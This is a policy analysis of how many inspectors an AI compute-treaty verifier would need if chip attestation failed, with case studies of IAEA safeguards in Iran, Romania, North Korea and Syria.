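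Shavit suggests reducing travel by bringing the sampled chips to a neutral inspection site. AI chips usually sit in servers that technicians can remove easily, and the owner could take out the storage drives first. Some owners might prefer this to having inspectors in the building. If inspectors did not have to travel at all, 500 of them could examine the 60,000 chips in 30 days. However, someone would have to guard the servers between the rack and the laboratory to stop an operator from substituting sound chips.

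Operators would also lose computing time. As a rough estimate, Baker assumes that examining one chip puts 100 chips out of use for a day. On that assumption, each site would lose 1 percent of its capacity for the month in the base case. In a search for ten altered chips, it would lose 86 percent, and shutting the site down would be simpler.

### How this compares with real inspectorates

The IAEA has a core group of just over 275 inspectors for all the states where it applies safeguards, its nuclear checks. The heise online article *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* gives a figure of 350, but the agency's own publications give 275 or 280. The article also describes the IAEA as the largest organisation of its kind and names the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) as its counterpart, so an AI verifier could not simply borrow 670 inspectors from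 a larger body.

The difference is greater in days of work. In 2023, the IAEA spent 14,302 days in the field on 3,136 verifications. The base case uses 20,000 inspector-days in one month, about 40 percent more than the agency spent in all of 2023. Even the version with 200 inspectors uses 6,000 that month.

According to the IAEA's *A Day in the Life of a Nuclear Safeguards Inspector*, around 280 inspectors spent over 14,600 days in the field in 2021, or about 52 days each. If the surge had to go on for years while engineers developed and installed better chips, repeating the base case every month would take 240,000 inspector-days a year, or about 4,600 inspectors working 52 field days each. The IAEA's safeguards department employs around 870 people, roughly two others for every inspector it regularly sends out. If an AI verifier needed the same ratio, the 670 inspectors of the first month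 would need some 1,450 support staff at headquarters and in laboratories.

Shavit arrives at a much smaller inspectorate. In that scheme, each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the model in its memory, which inspectors can trace back to a forbidden training run. The calculation assumes 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, and a training run of about 10^25 operations. To have a 90 percent chance of catching such a run within 30 days of its end, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. Recalculating with Shavit's formula and these inputs gives the same number. Shavit assumes that one inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year, so 232 inspectors would be enough, slightly fewer than the IAEA has.

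Shavit needs 232 people for 232,000 chips, or one person for every thousand chips a year. In a working year of 2,000 hours, that is two hours a chip, the same rate as in the base case. The base case needs 670 people for only 60,000 chips mainly because of its deadline, and partly because of travel. If the verifier had a year and the chips came to the inspectors, 60 people could examine all 60,000.

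Shavit's estimate of 232 inspectors needs updating for the number of chips. With 20.2 million chips, all as fast as the calculation assumes, it would roughly double to about 470. The estimate also assumes that the chips mostly work, which is a more serious obstacle to using it for a surge. The chip's own software writes the fingerprints, so they may be missing or false once attestation has failed. Inspectors could then only look for signs of tampering, which brings back the problem of p.

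Baker also concludes that inspection is manageable for a far larger stock of 2.5 billion chips. Inspectors would need to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year for a 90 percent chance of detection. The number is this low because Baker assumes a violation that uses 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a whole year, so one round of sampling a year is enough. Monthly sampling would require examining twelve times as many. Baker calls these calculations extremely rough, and they do not cover a sudden failure. They do support the idea that sampling remains manageable as the number of chips grows, so long as the violations of concern are large and slow.

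### Finding people who can do the work

Much of the work on each chip is routine. Inspectors have to find the right server, shut it down, open it and take photographs, and a data center technician could probably learn the procedure in a few weeks. But recognising a doctored chip or circuit board requires a hardware security specialist. Teams would also need someone who can trace the network cabling and, if they examine logs or rerun computations, someone who has trained large models. If each team of ten includes two hardware security specialists, the base case needs 134 of them on the same day.

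The people with these skills mostly work for organisations with an interest in the result. A chipmaker's engineers know best what its chips should look like, but they would be judging their employer's product at its customers' sites. Technicians from one cloud company would be inspecting a competitor's data halls.

Public bodies offer fewer conflicts of interest, but their staff do different work. Ansari notes that the British AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with the developers. That experience is useful for checking a model's properties but less useful for opening servers. Export-control officials know how chips are traded, but Ansari points out that the American chip controls do not themselves provide any way to verify who is using a chip after its sale, or for what, so enforcing them differs from inspecting data centers. Independent firms that evaluate models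 are in a similar position to the institutes, and may also depend on the developers for access and income. A verifier could recruit from all three groups, but none of them could serve as an inspectorate in its current form.

Training takes longer than the whole surge. The IAEA's *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P3)* (2025), a vacancy notice, describes a six-month training programme for new inspectors, from March to August 2026, for which they must be continuously available. The notice appeared in 2025, so the time from advertisement to the end of training is at least eight months. An AI verifier might need only a shorter course, since its inspectors would have one narrow task and no radiation to deal with, but it would have to develop the course first.

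The same notice says that candidates may have to undergo reference and background checks. States would probably insist on more for people who will work near model weights and customers' data. A state may also want to do the vetting itself, and could then delay the surge by working slowly.

Nationality complicates recruitment further. The IAEA's safeguards staff come from nearly 100 countries, and its *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* reports to member states how many professionals each country has there. Member states would take the same interest in who a multilateral AI verifier employs. If the verifier kept American inspectors out of Chinese data centers and Chinese inspectors out of American ones, many of the people with relevant experience could not inspect the sites where it most needed them.

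A bilateral agreement could instead have each country inspect the other. Shavit mentions that Russia allowed American inspections of its missiles under the START treaties because it could inspect American missiles in return. If the United States and China each had half of the 200 sites, each would send about 335 of its own people to the other's sites. Neither country would have to believe that the inspectors were neutral, but each would have to accept a few hundred technically skilled citizens of a rival state in its most valuable buildings at the same time.

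States sometimes lend experts to the IAEA at their own expense. *Safeguarding a Nuclear Energy "Boom"* (Findlay, 2025) lists these "cost-free experts" among the ways to support the agency if nuclear power expands, along with extra funding and junior staff paid for by governments. Borrowing experts would be the quickest way to staff a surge in inspections, but it would make the inspected state wonder who the inspectors work for.

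Findlay thinks the slow pace of reactor construction gives the IAEA time to prepare for more work. An AI verifier would get no such warning of a chip flaw. It would have to recruit, vet and train reserve inspectors before anything went wrong, and keep their skills current. Governments may not want to pay hundreds of people to wait for an event that may never happen. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) describes a growing workload and strained budgets even for the agency's existing inspections, and says that improvements to its capabilities increasingly depend on voluntary contributions.

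### Which rules inspection can protect in time

A surge of inspections that takes 30 days to establish whether a violation is happening is useful only if the violation takes longer than that. For a training run, the duration can be estimated from the speed of the chips. Shavit puts the speed of an H100 at about 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers. If it is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, and a training run achieves half of the theoretical speed, each chip delivers about 10^15 useful operations a second. At that rate, 10,000 chips would complete a run of 10^24 operations, the limit in one draft AI treaty, in about 28 hours.

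| Size of training run | On 1,000 H100s | On 10,000 H100s | On 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 12 days | 28 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 10^25 operations | 116 days | 12 days | 28 hours |
| 10^26 operations | 3.2 years | 116 days | 12 days |
| 5 × 10^26 operations | 16 years | 1.6 years | 58 days |

According to Ansari, the second row is the size at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. If developers train with 16-bit numbers instead, all the times double.

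A rule against runs of 5 × 10^26 operations is the easiest of the four to protect. If inspectors visit a site of 100,000 H100s every 30 days, at least one visit will fall during the 58 days of the run, leaving the other parties about four weeks to respond. This assumes that the inspectors can recognise the run, which they cannot do just by examining chips for tampering. It also assumes that the site works alone and that its chips are no faster than H100s. Four such sites training one model together would finish in two weeks. With the chips that Shavit assumes, which are three times as fast, a single site would need 19 days, and a monthly visit could miss the run.

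Visiting inspectors could not verify compliance with a limit of 10^24 operations. A site of 100,000 H100s could exceed it in a single morning, and the teams in the base case take ten days to inspect each site. Inspectors would have to be on site continuously. Keeping two on duty around the clock takes about eight people working 40-hour weeks, so 200 sites would need nearly 1,700. They would still need working meters or network taps to learn that a forbidden run had begun.

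The limits between these two depend on how many chips the violator can use, which also helps in choosing d. In 30 days, 1,000 H100s can perform about 2.6 × 10^24 operations. If the limit is 10^24, about 390 altered chips are enough to break it in that time, and inspectors would have to examine about 770 chips at each site to be reasonably sure of finding one. If the limit is 10^25, a violator needs about 3,900 altered chips, and a sample of 78 is enough. These figures assume that the violator has to alter every chip used in the run. If altering one is enough, d falls to one, and inspectors would have to examine 95 percent of the chips at the site.

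Shavit's scheme is also limited as a model for a surge because it is designed to catch a training run within 30 days of its end, by which time the developer has the model and may have copied it. The prospect of being caught could still deter a state that fears the consequences. Shavit notes that a verifier can intervene earlier by setting the threshold at a fraction of the real limit and sampling chips continuously. Halving the threshold roughly doubles the number of chips to examine.

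All of these margins are shrinking. Ansari reports that the compute used for frontier training has doubled about every six months, and Shavit points out that better chips and more efficient algorithms both increase the number of samples needed to catch a model of a given ability.

Inspection works better for rules about hardware, because violations of those rules last. If an agreement allows a site 100,000 chips and it has 120,000, the extra chips will still be there next week unless someone moves them. The same is true of an unapproved building, or of a fast link between two clusters that are supposed to stay separate. Inspectors who arrive after three weeks can still find the violation, and the parties can still have it undone.

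Rules about hardware can also give inspectors more time to enforce rules about training. Under Scher and Thiergart's proposal for pods of 128 chips with slow links between them, a single pod of H100s would need about 90 days to perform 10^24 operations. If the slow links do prevent pods from working together, monthly inspections would be frequent enough even for the strictest limit in the table. A site could still complete a forbidden run every three hours until its operators had rewired its halls.

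Training an IAEA inspector takes six months. If a verifier began recruiting only after attestation failed, a single site of 100,000 H100s could finish three runs of 5 × 10^26 operations before the first class of inspectors finished training.

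## Iran: inspection after cameras and seals are lost

The IAEA already had trained inspectors when it began to lose its monitoring in Iran in 2021, so recruitment was not the obstacle. For more than four years, inspectors kept a nearly complete account of Iran's most highly enriched declared uranium by visiting the plants that held it, but they could not determine how many centrifuges (the spinning machines that enrich uranium) Iran had built. After the attacks of June 2025, they also lost track of most of the uranium.

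### What inspectors do when a seal or camera fails

A state declares how much uranium or plutonium it holds, and inspectors check the declaration with their own measurements. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International calls this accountancy the basic verification measure, and describes containment (such as seals) and surveillance (such as cameras) as complements to it. Inspectors don't need to remeasure material behind an intact seal, because the last measurement still holds. If the seal is broken or a camera has stopped recording, they have lost continuity of knowledge and need to measure again.

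How much inspectors measure depends on how much diverted material they must be able to detect, and how soon. Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, explains in UNIDIR's *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020) that written criteria set the scope, frequency and extent of routine inspections. The criteria include targets for quantity and timeliness. Quantity is measured in *significant quantities*, each roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive. For highly enriched uranium, one significant quantity contains 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that enrichment concentrates. The agency aims to detect the diversion of that amount within a month, according to *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), an IAEA report to its board.

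Suppose a store holds 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, in 20 cylinders of 22 kg each, and an inspector finds the seal on the door broken. At that enrichment, a significant quantity is about 42 kg, or roughly two cylinders. Someone may have swapped two full cylinders for dummies. If the inspectors measure 16 of the 20 at random, they have a 3 percent chance of missing both dummies, and with so few cylinders they might as well measure them all. A more careful thief would take 2.2 kg from every cylinder. Weighing the cylinders would reveal that, unless the thief had made up the weight with less enriched uranium, in which case analysing the contents would reveal it.

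The inspectors can do all this without knowing what happened while the seal was broken, because they are checking whether the uranium is still there. Heinonen writes that if they find a discrepancy, the state first gets a chance to explain it, and that a discrepancy involving a significant quantity goes to the director general as a possible anomaly. FDD (2017), a Washington research group, adds that the agency's staff look into the reasons for a failure, ask the state to correct it, and may develop sturdier equipment.

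Remeasuring nuclear material doesn't replace everything a camera would have recorded. Heinonen's examples of violations include irradiating undeclared uranium in a declared reactor to produce plutonium, then removing the irradiated uranium. The declared stock would be unchanged, so measuring all of it again wouldn't reveal the violation. A forbidden training run on declared chips would likewise leave the chip inventory unchanged.

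### Regular inspections with fewer records, 2021 to 2025

Iran cut back monitoring in February 2021, after the United States had left the 2015 nuclear deal and reimposed sanctions. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) describes what the agency lost that month:

- Iran stopped applying its Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. The agency received no more updated declarations under it and could no longer use it to visit other locations.
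- Iran stopped giving early notice of new nuclear facilities, which it was supposed to do as soon as it decided to build them.
- Inspectors lost access to the workshops where Iran makes centrifuge parts and assembles and tests the machines.

In September 2021, Iran agreed to prolong the monitoring of some activities, and Western governments dropped a planned rebuke at the IAEA's board, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *France Says IAEA Governors Must Help Send Strong Message to Iran*. Iran removed cameras in June 2022 and let the IAEA reinstall some of them in 2023.

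A camera restored after a gap records only what happens from then on. To work out how many centrifuges Iran had, the IAEA would also have needed a reliable count from the day the camera was restored, and it had none. In June 2026 the agency said it had lacked access to the workshops since February 2021 and could not provide any information on Iran's current inventory of centrifuges.

A fairly small error in that count would matter. In November 2024 the Institute for Science and International Security, another Washington research group, estimated how fast Iran could make 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium, which it counts as enough for one weapon. Four cascades (linked groups) of advanced centrifuges would need a week or less if they started from part of the 60 percent stock. If each cascade had 166 machines, like one at Iran's Fordow plant, the four would have about 660 centrifuges. The Institute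 thought the agency might not detect this promptly, even at a known plant, if Iran delayed the agency's inspectors. A week is also much shorter than the agency's one-month goal for detection.

Inspectors kept far better track of the uranium, because they went on visiting the declared plants. In November 2024, the IAEA (2024) told its board that the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz were under regular inspection. At Fordow, the agency came close to a surge in inspections. When Iran began enriching uranium there to 20 percent with advanced centrifuges, the agency increased the frequency of inspections with Iran's agreement, according to Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation. On another occasion, the agency complained that Iran had substantially changed the plant's setup for making highly enriched uranium without telling it in advance. Crisis Group reports that the agency again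 inspected more often and more intensively, but said it still required some other measures. The head of Iran's atomic energy organisation called the agency's report incorrect.

Figures from just before the war suggest that regular visits worked for this material. The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg, or 98 percent. The agency estimated the remainder from Iran's information and the plants' operating records. More than four years after the cuts, inspectors could still account for nearly all of Iran's most sensitive declared material because they could measure it at each visit. They had no current count of the centrifuges that produced it, because Iran was building those in workshops they could not enter.

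Visits to declared plants also did little to settle older questions about undeclared ones. On 12 June 2025, the agency's board found Iran in non-compliance for failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several locations.

### Access after the strikes

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities between 13 and 24 June 2025, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The agency stopped inspecting when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. At the end of July, the agency reminded Iran that the check on its highly enriched uranium was already overdue under the one-month goal.

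Inspectors returned in late August, but only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant. On 9 September, Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all declared facilities, including the bombed ones. In October and November, inspectors made ten visits to seven of the 13 facilities the strikes had not affected. On 20 November, the agency's board passed a resolution asking for detailed reports on Iran's uranium and centrifuges, and Iran terminated the Cairo agreement the same day. Iran's foreign minister said the resolution had disrupted cooperation, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. But the agency had reported eight days earlier that Iran had taken no steps to implement the agreement.

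Iran continued to admit inspectors to undamaged facilities for a while. By 27 February 2026, they had visited 12 of the 13 at least once since the strikes. The exception was a power plant in the early stages of construction that held no nuclear material. Inspectors had not visited any of the eight facilities that the strikes had affected, or a new enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had announced the day before the war. They had been about to visit the Isfahan plant when the attacks began.

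These visits gave some assurance about the places inspectors reached. At two facilities, a research reactor in Tehran and a plant that produces medical isotopes, the IAEA could confirm that nobody was reprocessing (chemically separating material from irradiated fuel or targets) as of late December 2025. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and the agency stopped its inspections once more. In June, less than six months after the earlier finding, the IAEA could no longer say whether anyone was reprocessing at either facility.

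From then until November 2026, inspectors returned only to Bushehr, in early June and again from 12 to 15 September. The reactor there runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5 percent (Los Angeles Times, *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026), so inspectors learned nothing there about the uranium enriched to 60 percent, which worried the agency most. By mid-November, the agency had not verified that material for 17 months. It told its members that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material (Arab News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*).

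The agency has used commercial satellite images to make up for some of the lost access. Early in 2026, the images showed vehicles regularly coming and going at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent. The vehicles might have been moving uranium or clearing rubble. The agency asked to inspect the tunnels and their contents, and Iran replied that the tunnels had come under illegal military attack. ThePrint reported in February 2026 that the agency and Western powers believed most of the 60 percent uranium was still intact. This may well be right, but nobody has measured the uranium since the war began.

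### Missing records, closed doors and damaged sites

Better access would fill only some of the gaps in the IAEA's knowledge. Some gaps exist because nobody kept a record the agency could use, others because Iran has kept inspectors out, and others because sites are damaged or unsafe.

| What the IAEA cannot establish | Main cause | What inspectors could do if they returned |
|---|---|---|
| How many centrifuges Iran has built since February 2021 | No usable record | Count the machines Iran shows them, without ruling out others |
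| Whether declared uranium is still at undamaged sites other than Bushehr | No access since the attacks of February 2026 | Measure it again |
| How much uranium is left in the bombed plants | Damage and no access | Measure what they can reach and estimate losses |
| Where the 60 percent uranium is | No access, possibly damage | Measure it where Iran says it is, and look for any shortfall |
| What is in the new plant at Isfahan | Never inspected, exact location unknown | Record its design and contents from the first visit on |

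Iran's ambassador to the agency blames the war alone for the loss of continuity of knowledge. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Najafi (2026) told the board in September that the attacks had made safe access "materially impossible". He pointed out that the agency had been the first to stop inspections, when it withdrew its inspectors for safety reasons. He also cited Articles 61 and 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which he reads as allowing a state to suspend an obligation when unforeseen events make it impossible to perform or radically change the circumstances. He said Iran had not suspended its obligations but was unable to carry them out. However, Iran's president had signed a law suspending cooperation the year before.

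The IAEA answers that Iran cannot make its cooperation conditional on the removal of perceived threats, and cannot suspend the agreement under any circumstances. Director General Rafael Grossi told the UN Security Council in October that inspectors had been available to return for many months. He said Iran was also withholding access to intact sites, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*.

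Najafi has a strong case on the uranium. Inspectors had verified 98 percent of Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent when the bombing began, and they stopped because of it. Iran let them into nearly all the undamaged facilities before the second round of attacks. The danger of further attack was also real. By Najafi's account, the United States resumed its attacks in the summer of 2026, three weeks after the two countries signed a memorandum.

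Iran closed its centrifuge workshops to inspectors more than four years before the war, so the war can't explain the loss of access there. It also doesn't fully explain why the agency still lacks documents. The agency offered to examine the design of the new plant at Isfahan at the atomic energy organisation's headquarters in Tehran, which would have avoided a site visit. It also asked for a written report on the bombed facilities and their uranium, which Iran had agreed to provide under the Cairo agreement. By June 2026 it had received neither the design information nor the report, and in November it still did not know exactly where the new plant was.

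Iran may see even a written report as dangerous, because it would have to say where the uranium is. In November Iran complained to the agency about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and stressed that nobody should disclose or exploit what inspectors learn. A government that expects more air strikes has reason to worry about leaks. But Iran would also have reason to withhold the report if it had moved some of the uranium to a secret site, and outsiders can't tell which explanation is true.

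Najafi's remark that the agency has never reported the diversion of "even one gram" is stronger evidence against diversion before June 2025 than after. Inspectors regularly measured the declared uranium until then and would probably have noticed if much had gone missing, but they have not been able to check it since.

Even with full access, inspectors may not be able to account for all the uranium at damaged sites. The Institute for Science and International Security describes the Isfahan tunnel complex as heavily damaged, while ThePrint says it appears to have escaped destruction. If the strikes buried or scattered some of the uranium, a new measurement would show a shortfall even if nobody had taken any. The agency would then have to judge whether Iran's account of the losses was honest, without camera footage from the months in between.

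### How a broken chip check would differ

Iran's refusals are weak evidence that a state would refuse a surge in inspections after an accidental failure of technical verification. Iran chose to end much of the monitoring before the war, whereas a flaw in an AI chip might be nobody's fault. When researchers announced the flaw, every party to the agreement would lose the same assurance at once. Each would want to know whether the others had exploited it, so each would have a reason to accept more inspections itself. That situation is closer to the episode at Fordow, where the agency proposed more frequent inspections and Iran agreed, than to anything since June 2025.

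The events in Iran show how agreed access can be lost. Iran and the IAEA needed nearly three months after the first strikes to agree on new inspection procedures, and that agreement lasted ten weeks. If an AI treaty did not already specify what extra access the verifier gets after a failure, the parties would have to negotiate it while they were already suspicious of each other. An unrelated dispute, for example over trade or Taiwan, could then end the extra inspections.

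Even if the flaw was accidental, a state that discovered it a year before everyone else could have used it to hide a forbidden training run. That state would then want to delay the inspectors, and could do so by raising the same secrecy concerns that an honest state would raise. The verifier would be in the agency's position at Isfahan, where the refusal could have either an honest or a dishonest motive.

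The missing record is also a problem regardless of who caused the failure. AI computing resembles the centrifuge workshops more than the uranium stores, because the verifier needs to know what was produced while monitoring was down. Centrifuges are the easier case, because an inspector who finds an undeclared hall full of them has found a violation, even years later. A past training run leaves no comparable evidence in the data hall.

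Iran also shows that extra inspectors are of no use when a state doesn't let them in. The agency says it is ready to return at short notice, but doubling its staff in November 2026 would not have allowed it to verify any more of Iran's 60 percent uranium. The calculation that 670 inspectors could check 200 data centers in a month assumes that every state lets them in when they arrive.

In the years when inspections in Iran worked, the agency had a recent inventory that it had verified itself, and it returned often enough to keep that inventory up to date. An AI verifier could similarly prepare for the loss of attestation by regularly counting chips while attestation still works. It would then begin a surge of inspections with a reliable count of the hardware at each site, but it would have no reliable record of what the chips had computed unless it had also been collecting independent traffic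 or power records.

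## Romania and North Korea: the IAEA's special inspections

The IAEA's standard agreement with states lets it request a special inspection when routine access is not enough. According to *The Case for an Immediate IAEA Special Inspection in Syria* (Heinonen, 2010), the agency had tried this only twice by 2010. Romania invited the inspectors in 1992 and had their results within about four months. North Korea refused them in 1993, and the agency never managed to verify how much plutonium the country had.

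### What the agreement allows

Paragraph 73 of the IAEA's model agreement, known as INFCIRC/153, gives two grounds for a special inspection, neither of which requires evidence of a violation. The agency may inspect to check a *special report*, which a state must file if it may have lost nuclear material or if a change to the containment made it possible to remove some. It may also inspect if it considers the state's information, including its explanations and the results of routine inspections, inadequate for the agency to do its job.

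An inspection counts as special if it goes beyond the routine inspection effort or involves places or information outside routine access. The agreement caps routine work, so sending many more inspectors to a plant they already visit can make the inspection special. For a reactor, the cap is one sixth of a person-year of inspection annually. For a plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, it is 30√E inspector-days a year, but never less than one and a half person-years. E is the plant's inventory or annual throughput, whichever is greater, in a unit that weights material by type and enrichment. A plant with 400 of these units can receive up to 600 inspector-days a year, and a plant with four times as much can receive only twice as many.

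If an AI treaty copied this arrangement, a large surge in inspections would exceed the cap, and the verifier would have to negotiate it as a special inspection. The drafters could avoid that by adding a second, higher cap that applies when a technical check fails.

Under paragraph 77, the agency and the state must consult "forthwith" before a special inspection. The agency needs the state's agreement to enter additional locations, and there is no deadline for reaching it. Routine inspections, by contrast, need 24 hours' or a week's notice, and the agency can make some unannounced. If the two sides disagree, the state can ask the agency's Board of Governors to consider the question, or either side can take the dispute to three arbitrators. Arbitration could take months, since each side has 30 days just to name its arbitrator.

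Under paragraph 18, the Board can decide that an action is "essential and urgent" for verification and call on the state to take it without delay, even while arbitration is under way. If the state still refuses, the Board can find under paragraph 19 that the agency is unable to verify that no material has been diverted, without having to show that any was. It can then report the matter to the UN Security Council, and the agency's statute also lets it cut off technical assistance or suspend the state's membership rights. Heinonen points out in a survey for UNIDIR that the agency cannot physically prevent a diversion.

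Until the early 1990s, some governments thought inspectors should check only what states declared, and not go on what IAEA Bulletin's *Arms Control & Verification* (1997) calls "fishing expeditions". In 1991, it emerged that Iraq had pursued nuclear weapons in undeclared plants. In 1992, the Board reaffirmed that the agency could use special inspections to confirm that a state had reported all the material it should have, which meant going to undeclared places. This right was of little use unless the agency knew where to look, so Director General Hans Blix also obtained wider access to information. On 31 January 1992, the Security Council declared that its members would take appropriate measures if the agency reported a violation.

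The Board also decided that special inspections should take place "in rare occasions only", a phrase Heinonen thinks people have misunderstood. Most states keep their agreements, so special inspections are seldom needed, but he thinks the agency should not hesitate to use them when they are.

### Romania invites the inspectors

In December 1985, Romania's communist government carried out laboratory experiments in separating plutonium from irradiated fuel without reporting the material or the facility to the IAEA. Its successor disclosed the work in May 1992 and asked for a special inspection. Blix told the Board in June that Romania had been in non-compliance, and he reported the results in September.

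The Board adopted no resolution. According to UNIDIR, the Board's chair took note of non-compliance "by the former regime", and the Board had the matter reported to the Security Council for information only. The case received little press coverage. From 2004, the agency concluded every year that all of Romania's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

Romania shows how quickly the agency can finish an inspection when nobody resists. The inspectors already knew what to look for, and the government that admitted them had no reason to protect the people responsible. Something similar could happen after a flaw in AI chips was discovered. A state with clean records might invite inspectors in before anyone asked, and the other parties would wonder about the states that had not. But Romania provides no evidence about what a state does when it has something to hide or believes its secrets are at risk.

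### North Korea refuses

North Korea's safeguards agreement entered into force in April 1992. The next month, North Korea declared that it had separated a small quantity of plutonium from damaged fuel rods from its experimental reactor, in a single operation in 1990. Separation produces plutonium and radioactive waste. The isotopes in both depend on how long the fuel spent in the reactor and under what conditions, so plutonium and waste from the same operation should match.

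North Korea's plutonium and nuclear waste did not match. In a briefing published by the IAEA (1993), Blix compared them to two gloves from different pairs. The mismatch suggested that North Korea had plutonium it had not declared and waste it had not shown the inspectors. The analysis suggested several operations, but the inspectors could not determine from it whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

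Blix decided to look for the waste because it is much harder to hide than plutonium. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, while each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. The search led to two places at the Nyongbyon nuclear centre. One was a building that agency officials had visited in September 1992. They had seen a single storey containing military equipment, but satellite pictures taken during construction showed a lower storey that landscaping had since concealed. Pictures from that autumn showed that workers had tried to disguise the other site by covering it with earth, removing the road to it, and planting trees and shrubs.

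Blix first tried to avoid a special inspection. In late November he asked to visit under North Korea's earlier open invitation, because he thought this would be more acceptable and "less dramatic". Two months of meetings followed. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) records North Korea's objections that the sites were military and that the agency was using information from a third party. Blix formally requested a special inspection on 9 February 1993, about seven months after the first inconsistencies appeared.

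| Date | Event | Time since the request |
|---|---|---|
| 9 February 1993 | The agency requests a special inspection | – |
| 25 February | The Board calls access essential and urgent | 16 days |
| 12 March | North Korea announces that it will leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty | 31 days |
| 1 April | The Board finds non-compliance and refers the case to the Security Council | 51 days |
| 11 May | The Security Council calls on North Korea to comply | 91 days |
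| May 1994 | North Korea unloads the reactor's fuel | 15 months |
| October 1994 | North Korea and the United States agree on a freeze | 20 months |
| December 2002 | North Korea expels the inspectors | Almost 10 years |

The formal procedure worked quickly, and the case reached the Security Council seven weeks after the request. The Board saw the satellite pictures in a closed session and adopted its February demand without a vote. It rejected the argument that military sites are exempt, although Blix offered to discuss ways to protect legitimate secrets without weakening the inspection.

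The Council could not get inspectors into the two additional sites the agency had asked to visit either. In May, the UN Security Council (1993) adopted a resolution that recalled an earlier statement encouraging the agency to continue its consultations. North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the treaty in June, but it let inspectors do little more than maintain seals and cameras. After September it allowed no inspections for the rest of the year, according to a later IAEA report. In December, Blix told the Board that the remaining measures no longer gave meaningful assurance even about the declared installations.

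The IAEA then lost important evidence. Inspectors could have used the fuel in the experimental reactor to determine whether it was the original load, as North Korea claimed, or had replaced an earlier load used to make plutonium. In May 1994 North Korea hastily unloaded the fuel in a way that prevented them from working out its history. An AI company would need far less than 15 months to delete its training logs. A treaty would therefore have to require operators to hand over sealed copies of their records as soon as a technical check fails, before the parties start arguing about access to buildings.

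The freeze of October 1994 put inspectors at Nyongbyon continuously for eight years, but it postponed verification of North Korea's first declaration. Apart from one unfinished reactor, inspectors could not verify anything away from Nyongbyon until a promised pair of Western-designed power reactors was well advanced. Carlson (2020), in *IAEA Safeguards in North Korea*, notes that the freeze did not address the possibility of secret enrichment plants and that it collapsed over this issue. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) records 17 rounds of technical talks without progress on the main issues. In 2000 the agency estimated that it would need three to four years of full cooperation to verify the declaration. It never got that cooperation, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

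The freeze may still have been worthwhile, since it stopped work at the known plutonium plants while it lasted. But it also showed that inspectors brought in to replace a failed check can be on site every day for years under terms that prevent them from answering the original question.

### Why the agency did not use the power in Syria

In September 2007, Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in Syria, and the IAEA later received information that the building had been a nuclear reactor. Syria let inspectors visit once, in June 2008. They found chemically processed uranium particles, but Syria then resisted requests for more information and for access to other sites.

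In November 2010, shortly after leaving the agency, Heinonen argued that special inspections were meant for this kind of impasse. He wanted one at Dair Alzour and at any other sites that might have been connected to it. He warned that if the agency let such cases drag on, they would become more complicated and its authority would suffer.

The agency did not request a special inspection in Syria. In May 2011 it concluded from the information it had that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. In June the Board found Syria in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. The formal procedure had reached the same stage with North Korea, but this time the agency got there without a special inspection. It still had not learned where the uranium came from. In October 2011 Syria offered conditional access to the bombed site but refused to discuss the others.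 The UNIDIR survey records no further progress by late 2019.

A special inspection might have settled the matter if Syria had agreed. Given how Syria had responded to milder requests, it seems more likely that it would have refused. A refusal would have given the Board a second ground for a finding it could already make. A special inspection would also have needed political support. When the Board discussed the first findings in 2008, its members disagreed about what to do and adopted no resolution.

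### Access without an accusation

Since 1997, the agency has had a less dramatic way to visit places outside its routine inspections. A state that accepts the Additional Protocol declares more of its nuclear activities and grants *complementary access*, which covers any place on a nuclear site, closed-down facilities, some manufacturing plants, and other locations that the agency identifies. Inspectors must normally give 24 hours' notice, but if they are already at a site, they can ask to see another building there with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. By contrast, Blix spent more than two months trying to arrange an informal visit to Nyongbyon before he made his formal request.

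South Korea is the best evidence that the protocol has partly replaced special inspections. Its protocol entered into force in February 2004. When South Korea submitted its first declaration under the protocol that August, it told the agency about unreported experiments in enriching uranium with lasers. Heinonen writes that the agency could have invoked a special inspection there and in Libya, but did not need to because both countries gave it all the access it asked for.

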